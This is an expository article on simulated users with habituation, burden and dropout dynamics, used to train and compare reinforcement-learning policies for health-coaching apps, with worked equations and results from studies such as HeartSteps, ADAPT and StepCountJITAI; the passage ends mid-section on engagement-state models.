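# Simulated users with motivational dynamics for training and testing coaching policies

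## What simulated users are and why coaching systems are trained on them

A simulated user is a computer program that stands in for a person who receives coaching. It takes a coaching action as input, such as a prompt, praise, a reward or no message, and outputs a response, such as the number of steps walked, a blank survey or a deleted app. Designers of coaching apps use simulated users because the rule that decides when an app sends a prompt has many settings, and trials with real people are too slow and too small to test them all. More advanced simulators also model motivation, so that each coaching action changes how the simulated person responds to later ones.

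*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes the ADAPT trial, which was planned to start in autumn 2026 with about 150 cardiac rehabilitation patients and 36 weeks of follow-up. For half of the patients, an algorithm will decide twice a day, from Monday to Saturday, whether the phone shows a suggestion to be active, such as taking a walk. Participants answer weekly questions about how they feel about being active. The algorithm is designed to raise that score over the whole study, rather than the step count, on the theory that people who come to like exercise are more likely to keep it up.

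### States, actions, rewards and policies

Suppose that on Tuesday afternoon the algorithm has to either send a participant a suggestion or stay silent. This choice is the *action*. The *state* is the information the algorithm has at that moment: recent step counts, whether the participant wears her wristband and opens the app, and estimates of her current feelings about exercise and of how useful she finds the app. The *reward* is the number the algorithm is designed to accumulate, which in ADAPT is the weekly score. Other systems use a reward that can be measured sooner. HeartSteps, an earlier walking app, used the step count in the thirty minutes after each decision (Gazi, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)*).

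A *policy* is a rule that maps states to actions. In ADAPT, it gives a probability of sending, which the designers keep between 0.1 and 0.9 so that both sending and not sending keep occurring and researchers can compare them later. Adding a description of how each action changes the state gives a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form of a problem in which one decision affects the next. Karine, Klasnja and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of Context Inference Error and Partial Observability*, write its central element as P(s′|s, a), the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s.

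Because rewards arrive over months, the algorithm needs an exchange rate between early and late ones. The *discount factor*, written γ, supplies it. The algorithm maximizes the sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the immediate reward and r₁, r₂ and so on are the later ones. With γ = 0.9 per week, a reward ten weeks away counts for about 35 per cent of an immediate one. With γ = 0.5 it counts for a tenth of one per cent.

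The value of γ can determine whether a prompt is worth sending. Suppose a prompt brings 60 points of reward this week but irritates the person, which reduces reward by 20 points in each of the next five weeks. With γ = 0, the later losses don't count, and the prompt is worth 60 points. With γ = 0.5, the losses add up to about 19 points, so the prompt is still worth sending. With γ = 0.9, they add up to about 74 points, so sending it is a mistake.

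An algorithm that works with γ = 0 is a *contextual bandit*. It estimates the immediate reward of each action in the current state and learns which is larger. Full reinforcement learning sets γ above zero, so it must also learn how each action affects later rewards. Most systems in use are bandits, as Liu and colleagues point out, although their developers know that messages have after-effects.

In *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022) explain why they chose a bandit for Oralytics, an app that sends messages about tooth-brushing, even though they expected yesterday's message to affect how receptive someone is today. Each user would supply only 140 decisions, and brushing times vary a great deal for reasons no sensor records, so an estimate of long-run effects could be mostly noise. When data are scarce, a discount factor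 below the true one can lead to a better policy, and a bandit sets it to zero. The argument is sound for 140 noisy decisions, but the bandit reduces error by optimizing immediate reward, which is the wrong quantity when messages also affect later days.

How far ahead a coaching policy should look is therefore an open design question, and *Nonparametric Estimation of Optimal Stochastic Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions for Distal Outcomes* (2026) notes that there is little empirical or practical guidance on it in mobile health. Liu and colleagues used a simulator to decide, and in all three versions of it, a discount factor of γ = 0.9 produced higher cumulative scores than γ = 0.5. However, the standard algorithm with γ = 0.9 did no better than sending suggestions at random half the time. Only a version with a reworked reward, which divides each weekly score among the twelve decisions before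 it, did better than random.

### Just-in-time interventions and micro-randomized trials

Health researchers call a programme like ADAPT or HeartSteps a just-in-time adaptive intervention (JITAI). *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs) in Mobile Health* (Nahum-Shani, Smith and colleagues, 2016) defines this as a design that aims to give the right type and amount of support at the right time, by adapting to a person's changing internal state and surroundings. Its terms correspond directly to those of reinforcement learning. The "tailoring variables" that determine the support are the state, the intervention options are the actions, and the "proximal outcome", the short-term effect a message should have, is usually the reward. The "distal outcome" is the long-term goal, such as staying active for years. No single message produces it, but designers hope the proximal outcomes will add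 up to it.

The standard way to learn which messages work is the micro-randomized trial, which Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Micro-Randomized Trials*. An ordinary randomized trial assigns each person once, to the app or to a control group. It shows whether the whole package worked on average, but it isn't designed to show whether a lunchtime prompt works better than one after dinner. A micro-randomized trial randomizes each person again at every decision point. HeartSteps had five of these a day: the morning commute, lunch, mid-afternoon, the evening commute and after dinner. At each one, the app sent a suggestion with a probability of 40 per cent, or two a day on average. Over 42 days that gives 210 randomized decisions per person, and researchers can compare the steps people take after a suggestion with those they take after no suggestion, both within and between people.

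These within-person comparisons are why a micro-randomized trial can make do with far fewer participants than a traditional factorial experiment, so long as the question is the average effect of a message. A policy demands more. It needs the effect in each state, and a policy that plans ahead also needs the after-effects over weeks. Here the data run out quickly:

- Oralytics was to have about 70 users for ten weeks each. The earlier study on which its designers could draw covered 32 users for 28 days, and none of them had received a message.
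- ADAPT will make at most 432 decisions per person, but these share 36 weekly scores, some of which will be missing. Of the 43 people who had completed its preparatory trial, 28 remained for building the simulator once the researchers had excluded those with too little data and those whose scores were already near the top of the scale.
- HeartSteps II ran for a full year. For a model of engagement and walking, *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* (2025) could use ten of its participants, because the others did not meet its criteria for missing data and for variation within the day.

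The field is also young. *Personalized interventions for behaviour change* (2024), a review of 62 JITAIs, found that 71 per cent of them aimed to evaluate feasibility, acceptability or usability.

A team also cannot adjust its algorithm during the trial. Trella and colleagues compare the design decisions to a one-way door, because changing a registered protocol after the trial starts would endanger the validity of the results. Five design choices with three options each make 243 combinations, and the Oralytics trial alone was planned to take two years, so a team cannot test every combination on people.

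### The simulation loop

A simulator replaces the participants with a program that can run as often as the designers like. The environment that Karine and colleagues built for walking messages is small enough to follow in full. One pass through it goes like this:

1. The simulator holds a hidden user state. It consists of the user's context (stressed or not stressed), a level of habituation and a level of disengagement risk. The policy receives only part of this, for example a guess about stress that is wrong between 10 and 41 per cent of the time, depending on how noisy the researchers make the simulated sensor.
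2. The policy acts. It can stay silent, send a general message, or send a message suited to a stressed or to an unstressed person.
3. The state changes. Any message raises habituation and silence lets it fall, while a message for the wrong context raises the risk of disengagement. If that risk reaches its maximum, the user leaves and the run ends.
4. The simulator returns a reward, the step count. A message that fits the context adds the most steps and a general one adds fewer, and habituation shrinks both gains. Silence or a mismatched message adds none.
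5. The learning algorithm updates the policy so that actions with high returns become more likely. Depending on the method, it does this after each step or after a batch of complete runs.

Each run lasts at most 50 steps. Karine and colleagues do not limit the number of runs, so they present their results as upper bounds on what a method could achieve with the few interactions that real people allow.

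The hidden state distinguishes this loop from a replay of old records. A log records what happened after the messages the app sent, but a simulator must also generate responses to messages the app never sent, in sequences no participant went through. It can only do this from assumptions about how people change.

### Training a policy and comparing algorithms

Researchers use this loop for two different purposes, and the word "offline" has a different meaning in each.

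The first use is to train a policy, a rule for when to send which message, as Karine and colleagues do. This training is "offline" because all the learning takes place before any real person receives a message. The policy's quality depends directly on the simulator, and the policy can learn behavior based on errors in the simulated psychology (simulator exploitation).

The second is to compare candidate learning algorithms before a trial. Trella and colleagues state that their simulators are not for deriving a policy. They simulate whole trials in which each candidate starts learning from scratch on a fresh group of simulated users, and they score it by the average reward and by the reward of the users in the bottom quarter. They repeat this in several versions of the simulator, each of which reflects one of the team's concerns, such as that users differ more than the data suggest. Having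 chosen an algorithm offline, they use it in the real trial, where it learns online from participants without the policies it learned in simulation.

ADAPT followed this second route. Liu and colleagues ran 200 simulated trials of 75 users each, drawn with replacement from the 28 fitted participant models, and compared each candidate with a policy that never sends anything. The algorithm will start with estimates from the records of the preparatory trial. Machine-learning researchers also use the term "offline reinforcement learning" for learning from such records, although it needs no simulator.

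Comparing algorithms requires a less accurate simulator than training one does. The simulator can be wrong about the size of an effect and still rank the candidates correctly, and the chosen algorithm can correct some errors once it is used with real people. But the algorithm will hardly correct an error about slow effects in a trial of a few months, and the choice between a bandit and a planner depends on those effects.

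Gazi and colleagues treat the comparison as one stage of a cycle. Data from one deployment go into a simulator, researchers use the simulator to help select the algorithm for the next deployment, and the new data go back into it. HeartSteps has developed this way over about a decade. A new deployment rarely includes the same people as the last, so the simulator has to represent a varied population, including people who lose interest, but does not need to copy specific individuals.

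### Why a simulated user needs memory

The simplest simulated user has no memory. Its response depends on the present moment and the present message, and what the app did last week makes no difference. Such a model may predict the next half hour quite well. For choosing a coaching policy it is inadequate, and the reason is visible in the equation for the long-run value of an action:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

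The first term is the expected immediate reward, and the second is the discounted value of the state that follows. If the user has no memory, the next state does not depend on the action, so the second term is the same for a message and for silence. The best action is the one with the larger immediate reward, whatever γ is, and a planner and a bandit would arrive at the same policy. If a message helps even slightly on average and nothing else about the moment affects the reward, that policy is to send one at every opportunity.

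One version of the Oralytics simulator lets brushing vary with the number of days a user has been in the study. This makes the simulated users less uniform, but the trend is the same whether or not the app sends messages, so a policy gains nothing by withholding them. A policy can gain from withholding messages only when the app's own actions cause the change in brushing.

In the first HeartSteps trial, suggestions had a large effect on walking at the start, but the effect shrank over the six weeks. ADAPT's design assumes that suggestions affect later feelings about exercise in two ways. A suggestion leads to more walking and more pleasant expectations of it, which raise the next weekly score. But too many suggestions, or badly timed ones, make the app seem less useful, so the participant wears the wristband less and opens the app less often, which lowers the score a week after that. Because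 the harm appears after the benefit, a policy that considers only the next score will not account for it.

Simulators represent four main kinds of memory. The first is habituation, in which a person responds less to a repeated message but may recover after a rest. The second is burden, the effort or irritation that each prompt adds. As burden builds up, the person may respond less and finally drop out for good. The third is intrinsic motivation, the desire to do an activity for its own sake, which outside rewards may weaken (the overjustification effect). The fourth carries past successes and failures forward through self-efficacy, a person's confidence that they can do what they intend, and habit, which makes an activity more automatic with repetition. *Evaluating Machine Learning–Based Automated Personalized Daily Step Goals* (Zhou, Fukuoka and colleagues, 2018) reports that fixed daily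 step goals can discourage people, and a loss of confidence may be one reason.

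## Habituation to messages and recovery

The first HeartSteps trial gives field evidence that coaching messages lose their effect over time. *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (Klasnja, Smith and colleagues, 2019) reports this six-week micro-randomized trial with 44 adults. At each decision point, the app randomly sent either no message, a suggestion to walk, or a suggestion to break up sitting. The outcome was the step count in the next 30 minutes, which averaged 253. A walking suggestion added 271 steps (107 per cent) at the start of the trial, but only 59 steps (24 per cent) on average over the six weeks. The drop implies that walking suggestions had little effect in the final weeks. Suggestions to break up sitting had no detectable effect on step counts.

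Habituation would explain this decline, but so would other causes, such as the novelty of the app as a whole wearing off. Everyone received suggestions at about the same rate, so the number of messages and the number of days in the study rose together, and the trend alone cannot separate their effects. Withholding messages would help only if habituation contributed to the decline.

The trial provides even less evidence about recovery. The app sent suggestions more often than in the design Klasnja and colleagues published in 2015, with only a 40 per cent chance of no suggestion at each decision point. With five decision points a day, a whole day without suggestions would occur by chance about once in 98 days, but the trial lasted 42 days. Anyone simulating how a user's response recovers after a week without suggestions therefore has to rely mostly on assumptions.

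### The equations of StepCountJITAI

Karine and colleagues made that assumption explicit in their environment for messages that encourage walking. In *StepCountJITAI*, Karine and Marlin (2024) added randomness to that environment and published the code. A full run has 50 time steps, each representing one day. The user's context is drawn independently each day from two equally likely values, so the policy can't affect it.

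The user's memory consists of two numbers between 0 and 1, habituation h and disengagement risk d. The table gives the complete update rules with the default parameters, where h′ and d′ are the values after the action.

| Action | Habituation h′ | Disengagement risk d′ | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 0.9h | d | 0.1 |
| General message | min(1, h + 0.05) | 0.9d | 0.1 + 50(1 − h′) |
| Message tailored to the right context | min(1, h + 0.05) | 0.9d | 0.1 + 200(1 − h′) |
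| Message tailored to the wrong context | min(1, h + 0.05) | min(1, d + 0.4) | 0.1 |

The day's context determines which of the two tailored messages is right. The baseline of 0.1 steps is practically zero, so the step count measures only what the messages add.

Each message adds a fixed amount to the user's habituation, h, while each silent day removes a tenth of its current value. For a fully habituated user, h takes seven silent days to fall below half its starting value and 22 to fall below a tenth. All messages add to the same h, so switching from one kind to another does not help the user recover.

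Unlike habituation, disengagement risk (d) does not change when the policy sends nothing. Only a general or correctly tailored message lowers it. A policy can exploit this by sending more messages to win back a user who is close to leaving. The run ends when d passes 0.99, which takes three wrongly tailored messages in a row if d starts at zero. After two, the policy has to send three general or correctly tailored messages before it can make another mistake without ending the run.

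In the original environment, only the context and the sensor reading are random. Karine and Marlin add variation at two levels. At the start of each run, the simulator uniformly draws new values for the four rates (the two increments and the two decays), so some simulated people habituate faster than others. In their main experiment, these values lie within 25 per cent of the defaults, which puts the habituation increment between 0.0375 and 0.0625. Each day, the simulator also draws h and d uniformly from within 10 per cent of the values the equations give, and the step count from a gamma distribution, which allows only positive values. A second version replaces the uniform distributions with beta distributions, which keep rates and states between 0 and 1.

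### Fifty days with one simulated user

A worked example shows how much a policy gains under these equations by not sending messages. It assumes that the policy always knows the context, the user starts with no habituation, and no randomness is added. The baseline of 0.1 is small enough to ignore.

If the policy sends a correctly tailored message every day, habituation is 0.05 after the first message, 0.10 after the second, and so on. The user walks 190 extra steps on day 1, 180 on day 2 and 10 on day 19. On day 20 habituation reaches 1 and the response is zero, where it stays for the remaining 30 days. The total is

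190 + 180 + … + 10 = 10 × (19 + 18 + … + 1) = 1,900 steps.

Now suppose the policy sends the same message every other day, 25 times in all. Between messages, habituation falls by a tenth. After the first three messages it stands at 0.05, 0.095 and 0.1355, and after message number k it is 0.5 × (1 − 0.9ᵏ), which never exceeds one half. Message k therefore brings 100 + 100 × 0.9ᵏ steps, and the total is

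25 × 100 + 100 × (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9²⁵) ≈ 2,500 + 835 = 3,335 steps.

Sending a message every other day instead of every day produces about 75 per cent more steps with half as many messages. Other regular schedules do worse than alternation. Sending messages for two days and skipping the third gives about 3,170 steps, and sending one message every three days gives about 2,720. Alternating until day 45 and then sending a message on each of the last five days does better, at about 3,510 steps, but only because the run ends on day 50, before the user's exhaustion can lower the step count.

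A contextual bandit cannot find the alternating schedule because it maximizes the immediate reward. Until day 20, a correctly tailored message always brings more steps that day than silence does, so the bandit keeps sending messages. Karine and Marlin compared three reinforcement-learning methods with Thompson sampling, a bandit method that chooses each action with roughly the estimated probability that it is the best. When the algorithms could observe context, habituation and risk, the reinforcement-learning methods reached about 3,000 steps per run and Thompson sampling about 1,500. The worked example predicts a gap of roughly this size from the equations alone. The experiment confirms that the algorithms can find what the designers put into the simulator, but it is not evidence that reinforcement learning beats bandits with real users.

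### Uncertain context and hidden habituation

A real app would not know the context or the level of habituation for certain. Karine and colleagues tested how much each gap in knowledge lowers performance, using two learning methods. The first, a deep Q-network (DQN), is a value-function method. It estimates the long-run value Q(s, a) of each action in each state and takes the action with the highest estimate. The second, REINFORCE, is a policy-gradient method. It adjusts the probability of each action directly, according to the rewards that followed it in complete runs, without estimating Q(s, a).

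They started with the context. The simulated sensor reading is the true context plus noise, and the simulator uses it to calculate the probability of each context. Most current JITAIs pass only the more likely context to the policy and discard the probability. When Karine and colleagues did the same, total reward at the highest error rates was about half what it was with a known context. They then gave the policy the probability itself. The second and third columns of the table show how many steps per run this added, and the last column shows the results of the test with hidden habituation and risk.

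| Wrong guesses about context | Gain from probabilities, DQN | Gain from probabilities, REINFORCE | Lead of REINFORCE over DQN with h and d hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 483 | 282 | 1,367 |
| 17% | 763 | 515 | 1,033 |
| 27% | 518 | 220 | 927 |
| 31% | 320 | 99 | 682 |
| 41% | 51 | −26 | 329 |

Probabilities help because the policy can use them to decide when to stay silent. At an error rate of 17 per cent, REINFORCE mostly sent tailored messages when the context was clear and chose silence more often as the context became doubtful. When it had only the best guess, it sent more tailored messages in doubtful cases and lost more users. At 41 per cent, nearly every case is doubtful, so the probabilities no longer distinguish the risky ones, and neither difference in that row is statistically significant. The exact sizes of the differences are uncertain because each condition had only three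 training runs, but the pattern is similar for both methods.

Karine and Marlin suggest that a general message may be the better choice when the context is too uncertain. REINFORCE instead learned to prefer sending no message, because under the equations a general message brings a quarter of the steps of a correctly tailored one but adds just as much habituation. Sending it therefore makes the user less responsive to later messages, when the context may be clearer.

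In the second test, Karine and colleagues hid h and d, which sensors can't measure and are hard to obtain even by asking, and instead gave the policy a marker that alternates daily between 0 and 1. Even with a perfectly known context, DQN fell from about 3,000 steps per run to about 1,500, less than the 1,900 that sending a correctly tailored message every day would produce, while REINFORCE fell only slightly.

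DQN and REINFORCE account for later rewards differently. DQN adds the immediate reward to its own estimate of the next state's value. When h is hidden, a fresh user and an exhausted one look identical, so that estimate mixes the two and the error spreads to the values that depend on it. REINFORCE adds up the observed rewards, and its learning rule remains correct when the policy has access to only part of the state. However, it needs more data, with 15,000 simulated runs compared with 1,000 for DQN.

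Part of the robustness of policy-gradient methods, which Karine and colleagues call remarkable, comes from this particular simulator. In the 50-day example, a policy with a 50 per cent chance each day of sending a correctly tailored message averages about 3,170 steps, 95 per cent of what strict alternation achieves. A policy that cannot observe habituation therefore loses little here as long as it sends messages about half the time. Users who recover at very different speeds would be a harder test, since no single rate of sending would suit them all.

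### ROGUE bandits: separate habituation for each message

In StepCountJITAI, silence is the only cure for habituation. Mintz, Aswani and colleagues (2017), in *Non-Stationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics*, start from a different idea, that people tire of particular messages. In their model, a ROGUE bandit ("reducing or gaining unknown efficacy"), each action has its own state x, which changes according to

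x′ = A·x + B·π + K,

where π is 1 if the policy takes that action and 0 if it takes another. If x would leave its permitted range, the model sets it to the nearest limit. The expected reward depends on x and on θ, a fixed number for the action's lasting appeal. Here a high x means a responsive user, so for habituation B is negative, and A and K determine how the response recovers.

One example in the paper has A = 0.6, B = −1 and K = 0.5, with x between 0 and 1. Taking a fully rested action (x = 1) once reduces x to 0.6 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.1, and the chance of a successful response falls from 69 to 56 per cent. If the policy then chooses other actions, x rises to 0.56, then to 0.84, and returns to 1 after three rests. The policy can therefore let one message recover while it sends another.

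The algorithm that Mintz and colleagues propose, ROGUE-UCB, makes each decision in three steps:

1. From past responses, it estimates θ and the starting state of every action by maximum likelihood, that is, it finds the values that make the observed responses most probable.
2. For each action, it calculates the highest expected reward today that is still compatible with the data (an upper confidence bound). Actions with few observations get generous bounds, so the algorithm tries them.
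3. It takes the action with the highest bound.

Theorists judge such algorithms by their *regret*, the total reward lost compared with an oracle that knows the true parameters. Mintz and colleagues prove that the expected regret of ROGUE-UCB can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of decisions T, provided the algorithm can keep telling the actions apart from the data. A bandit that assumes fixed rewards can settle on one message and lose about the same amount of reward every day, so its regret grows in proportion to T.

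The proof assumes that A, B and K are known. The algorithm learns how appealing each message is, but the designer has to supply the speeds of habituation and recovery, which are the hardest quantities to observe. ROGUE-UCB also compares only today's expected rewards. It accounts for how past messages have affected the user, but it doesn't save a strong message for later, and if silence were one of the actions, it wouldn't choose silence to improve later rewards.

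Li, Mintz and colleagues (2025), in *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics*, adapt the model to micro-randomized trials, which need random assignment. ROGUE-UCB is deterministic, so their algorithm, ROGUE-TS, uses Thompson sampling. It draws plausible values of θ and x from its current beliefs and takes the action that looks best under that draw. They prove that its regret grows no faster than T to the power 3/4. This guarantee is weaker than the logarithmic one, but it doesn't depend on how far apart the actions' rewards are. Halving the bound on average loss per decision takes 16 times as many decisions.

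As any such algorithm learns, it stops sending the messages that seem inferior, which leaves researchers with too few observations to estimate their effects. Li and colleagues therefore impose a minimum probability on every action. This minimum falls with more participants, a longer trial or a larger effect to be detected, and it rises with noise. It also includes the ratio (1 + A)/(1 − A), divided by the number of decisions, because the researchers don't know each user's starting state. If the state changes quickly, with A = 0.5, the ratio is 3. If it changes slowly, as when a user is slow to recover, with A = 0.9, the ratio is 19. In a trial of 210 decisions per person, a ratio of 19 alone requires a probability of 9 per cent for each action.

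### Parameters set by hand and parameters fitted to data

Karine and colleagues set the parameters of their environment by hand, and Karine and Marlin kept them as defaults. Neither paper reports fitting them to data. The recovery rate matters most because it is the only reason silence helps in this simulator. If a silent day removed 2 per cent of habituation instead of 10, the alternating schedule in the 50-day example would yield about 2,200 steps instead of 3,335. With no recovery, it would yield 1,900, the same as daily messages. All three recovery rates produce the same decline under daily messages, so data on that decline cannot show which rate is right.

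Mintz and colleagues also set the numbers in their first experiment by hand, including those in the example above. Li and colleagues drew theirs at random for a synthetic test, and they describe A, B and K as lying between 0 and 1. B is then never negative, so taking an action makes that action more effective. The test therefore contains no habituation, though it does show that the algorithm can track changing rewards.

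For their second experiment, Mintz and colleagues used data from a five-month weight-loss trial among adults at risk of diabetes, in which 30 people received an app with daily messages. They estimated how each participant responded to each of five categories of message, including knowledge, confidence and social support. In simulations of 1,000 days, ROGUE-UCB produced about 1,000 more steps a day than the next-best algorithm. There are good reasons to discount this large effect. All participants had received the same message on the same day, so the researchers could not cleanly separate the effect of a message from that of anything else that happened that day. The simulated users also followed the ROGUE equations, which only ROGUE-UCB was designed to assume. Finally, the regret proof does not apply to the tuned version of ROGUE-UCB that they tested.

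Li and colleagues' workplace data are a better basis because they come from a micro-randomized trial. Every half hour of an eight-hour working day, office workers received a prompt to stand, a prompt to move or no message, and the reward was the reduction in sitting time over the next 30 minutes. Random assignment separates the effect of a prompt from that of the time of day and creates gaps of different lengths between prompts, which make it possible to estimate recovery. Li and colleagues fitted the linear model with expectation maximization, which alternates between estimating the hidden states and estimating the parameters. On their scale, the lasting effect was 1.15 for the prompt to stand, 0.84 for the prompt to move and 0.39 for no message.

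Li and colleagues report that, in simulations with these fitted users, ROGUE-TS gained nearly one minute of standing per half hour over the next-best algorithm, although they also describe its rewards as close to those of ROGUE-UCB, which learned faster. Both algorithms needed a minimum probability to collect enough data to detect the effects of the prompts reliably. With it, they met the target and still lost less reward than choosing at random. The fitted recovery rates describe people who receive a decision every half hour at work, so they cannot fill the gap in StepCountJITAI, which requires an estimate of how much of a response returns after a day or a week without messages.

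## Burden, declining engagement and dropout

Users who ignore a message because they have grown used to it may still respond to a later one. But if a policy drives a user to delete the app, it loses all the reward it could still have gained from that person. Simulated users therefore need to drop out at about the same rate as users of real programmes, and for similar reasons.

### Retention in health apps and remote studies

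Eysenbach observed in *The Law of Attrition* (2005) that in any trial of an online health programme, a substantial share of participants stop using the programme or leave the trial. Of 1,161 people who started a 12-week self-help programme for panic disorder, 12 finished. Completion depends heavily on the setting. Among casual visitors to MoodGYM, an online programme for depression, 97 of 19,607 (0.5 per cent) completed all five modules, compared with 41 of 182 (22.5 per cent) in a trial where research assistants contacted the participants.

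People stop using phone apps just as fast. *Objective User Engagement With Mental Health Apps* (Baumel, Muench and colleagues, 2019) used independent traffic data on 93 apps with at least 10,000 installs each. Thirty days after installation, 3.3 per cent of the median app's users opened it. *Indicators of retention in remote digital health studies* (Pratap, Neto and colleagues, 2020) pooled data on 109,914 participants from eight studies run through phone apps. The median participant stayed for 5.5 days. In two of these studies, participants referred by a clinician stayed for a median of 44 days, compared with 4 days for patients who signed up themselves.

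Retention varies just as widely in newer studies. *Real-World Meditation App Engagement* (2026) followed 655 users of the meditation app Medito, and *The Usage Effects, Effect Modifiers, and Experiences of a Web-Based App* (2026) followed users of a web app for forming healthy habits. Two other programmes kept far more of their users than these did. *College Community–Based Physical Activity Support at a Public University* (2025) describes an activity app for students and staff at one university, and *Engagement and predictors of use of a smartphone app for migraine self‐management* (2025) analyses the use of a migraine app in a trial.

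| Programme | What counts as staying | Share staying |
|---|---|---|
| 93 mental health apps (median) | Opening the app on that day | 3.9% on day 15, 3.3% on day 30 |
| Medito | Using the app on that day | 28% on day 7, 19% on day 14, 16% on day 30 |
| Habit app, study completers only | Logging in at least once that week | 98% at the start, 29% in week 6, 20% in week 13 |
| University activity app | Not yet having abandoned the programme | 93% after 7 days, 64% after 30 days |
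| Migraine app | Still actively using the app | 84% after 12 weeks, 68% after 24 weeks |

The definitions account for some of the spread. Someone who meditates on days 29 and 31 but not on day 30 counts as absent on day 30, although they have not left. If a designer reads such a daily figure as the share of users who remain, the simulated users will drop out too quickly. The figures for the habit app, by contrast, overstate use, because they cover only the 382 people who completed the study, and the 777 who did not complete it used the app less.

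Even with a consistent definition of dropout, a designer cannot simply take a rate from the literature. *Attrition in Digital Self-Management Interventions* (2026), a review of programmes for fatty liver disease, reports average retention of 80 per cent, but its prediction interval for a new programme is 47 to 95 per cent.

### Reasons for disengaging

Retention curves show when people leave, but a simulator must also model why, because a policy can only prevent departures that its own actions cause. In *Understanding Disengagement in Just-in-Time Mobile Health Interventions*, Park and Lee (2023) gave 54 students an app for eight weeks that asked them to get up after 50 minutes of sitting. The main reasons for disengaging were boredom with repetitive prompts, alarms at bad moments, distrust of the app's feedback and rewards too low to motivate them. Students who were easily bored or had little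 self-control disengaged more.

A coaching policy can address the first two reasons by sending fewer prompts or timing them better. Distrust and low rewards depend mainly on how the app works, so a simulator that attributes every dropout to the number of prompts gives the policy more control over dropout than it would have with real users.

Park and Lee also describe how a well-timed alarm, a reward or a moment of reflection could bring people back for a new period of engagement. They point to "happy abandonment", a term from self-tracking research for when people stop using a tool because they have reached their goal and keep up the behaviour without it. Most simulators give no reward after a user leaves, so they count this success as a failure.

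### Leaving as a hazard

The simplest way to simulate leaving is to give each user a *hazard*, the probability that someone who is still present leaves on a given day. If the hazard on day k is hₖ, the share of users who remain after t days is

S(t) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₜ).

If the hazard h is the same every day, the survival curve is S(t) = (1 − h)ᵗ, and the median stay of 5.5 days corresponds to a hazard of about 12 per cent a day. Eysenbach found that the curves for MoodGYM and the panic programme were almost straight lines on a logarithmic scale, as a constant hazard would produce, although their horizontal axis was completed modules rather than days.

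A constant dropout hazard per calendar day fits poorly. It implies that someone who has stayed for eight days is as likely to leave the next day as someone who has just joined, so the median total stay among people who reach day 8 should be eight days longer than among all participants. Pratap and colleagues found that it was 25 days longer, so the hazard must fall with time.

The average dropout hazard can fall over time for two reasons. Each person may become less likely to leave, for instance as using the app becomes a habit, or the population may be a mixture from which the least interested leave first. If half the users have a hazard of 30 per cent a day and the other half 1 per cent, the average on the first day is 15.5 per cent. After 15 days, hardly anyone from the first half remains and the average is down to 1.2 per cent, although no one's own hazard has changed. The retention curve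 alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but they have different implications for coaching. If prompts multiply a person's hazard, sending everyone fewer prompts in the first weeks helps when each person's hazard starts high and then falls. In the mixture, the low-hazard users are no more likely to drop out on a given day in the first week than in the tenth.

When the hazard depends only on the day or on fixed traits, the coaching policy has no influence on it. Users leave on the same schedule whatever the app sends. To change this, the designer can use a proportional hazards model, which Eysenbach recommends for analysing attrition:

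hₜ = h₀(t) × exp(βBₜ).

Here h₀(t) is the baseline hazard, Bₜ is a measure of burden, such as the number of prompts in the past week, and β determines how strongly burden increases dropout. With a baseline hazard of 1 per cent a day, 40 per cent of users remain after 90 days. If daily prompts raise the hazard to 1.5 per cent, 26 per cent remain.

The expected loss from each prompt is the increase in the chance of leaving multiplied by the value of all the coaching the user would otherwise still receive. In the first HeartSteps trial, a walking suggestion added 59 steps on average. If a suggestion also raised the chance of leaving by one percentage point, it would be worth sending only to users who stood to gain fewer than 5,900 steps from the rest of the programme, which is about the gain from 100 suggestions.

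There is some experimental evidence that the programme itself affects who stays. Eysenbach cites a randomized trial in which, after six weeks, researchers could still follow up 89 per cent of the control group, 85 per cent of those assigned to the BluePages website and 75 per cent of those assigned to MoodGYM. However, the trial compared whole programmes, and estimating β requires measuring the effect of one more prompt.

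### Thresholds and absorbing states

Another approach lets irritation accumulate until the user leaves. Suppose each prompt adds 1 unit, a fifth of the total fades every day, and the user leaves when the total exceeds 4. With a prompt every day, the user leaves on day 8. With a prompt every weekday, starting on a Monday, the user leaves on the second Friday. With four prompts a week, from Monday to Thursday, the total peaks at about 3.7 and the user never leaves.

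In this model, the policy fully controls dropout. StepCountJITAI's disengagement risk works similarly, but only mismatched messages raise it. The sharp limit is a weakness because a policy can learn to stop just short of it without penalty, whereas no real coach knows a person's limit. If the designer samples a different limit for each user and hides it from the policy, every additional prompt carries some risk of dropout.

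A third option is a Markov chain with an *absorbing* state, which a user can enter but never leave. *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Killian, Jain et al., 2023) simulates a diabetes programme in which a care team can contact only some of its patients each month, for example 75 out of 300. A patient is Engaged after responding to a contact, in Maintenance while using the app without responding, and in Dropout after abandoning it permanently. Without a contact, 12.2 per cent of Maintenance patients aged 30 to 44 drop out each month, compared with 9.3 per cent of those aged 45 to 54 and 7.7 per cent of those aged 55 to 64. With a contact, the rate is 3 per cent for all ages.

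This hazard depends on the user's state and on the action, so the policy can influence it, but only in one direction. In the model, contacting a patient never does harm, and the policy leaves patients alone only because its budget is limited. That assumption may be reasonable for calls from a care team. But automated prompts cost almost nothing to send, so under the same model the policy would send one to every patient at every opportunity.

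Killian and colleagues took the rates without contact from a diabetes prevention programme that met mainly in person, because comparable figures for digital programmes were not readily available. The 3 per cent rate is an assumption, so the effect of coaching on dropout, which is the difference between the two rates, depends on that assumption. Because Dropout is an absorbing state, the model also excludes the kind of return that Park and Lee observed.

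### An engagement state that responds to coaching

Before people leave, they usually respond less and less. Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, model this decline with a single number x, the patient's current capacity to engage with treatment. From one day to the next it changes according to

x′ = a·x + b·u + c·d + w.

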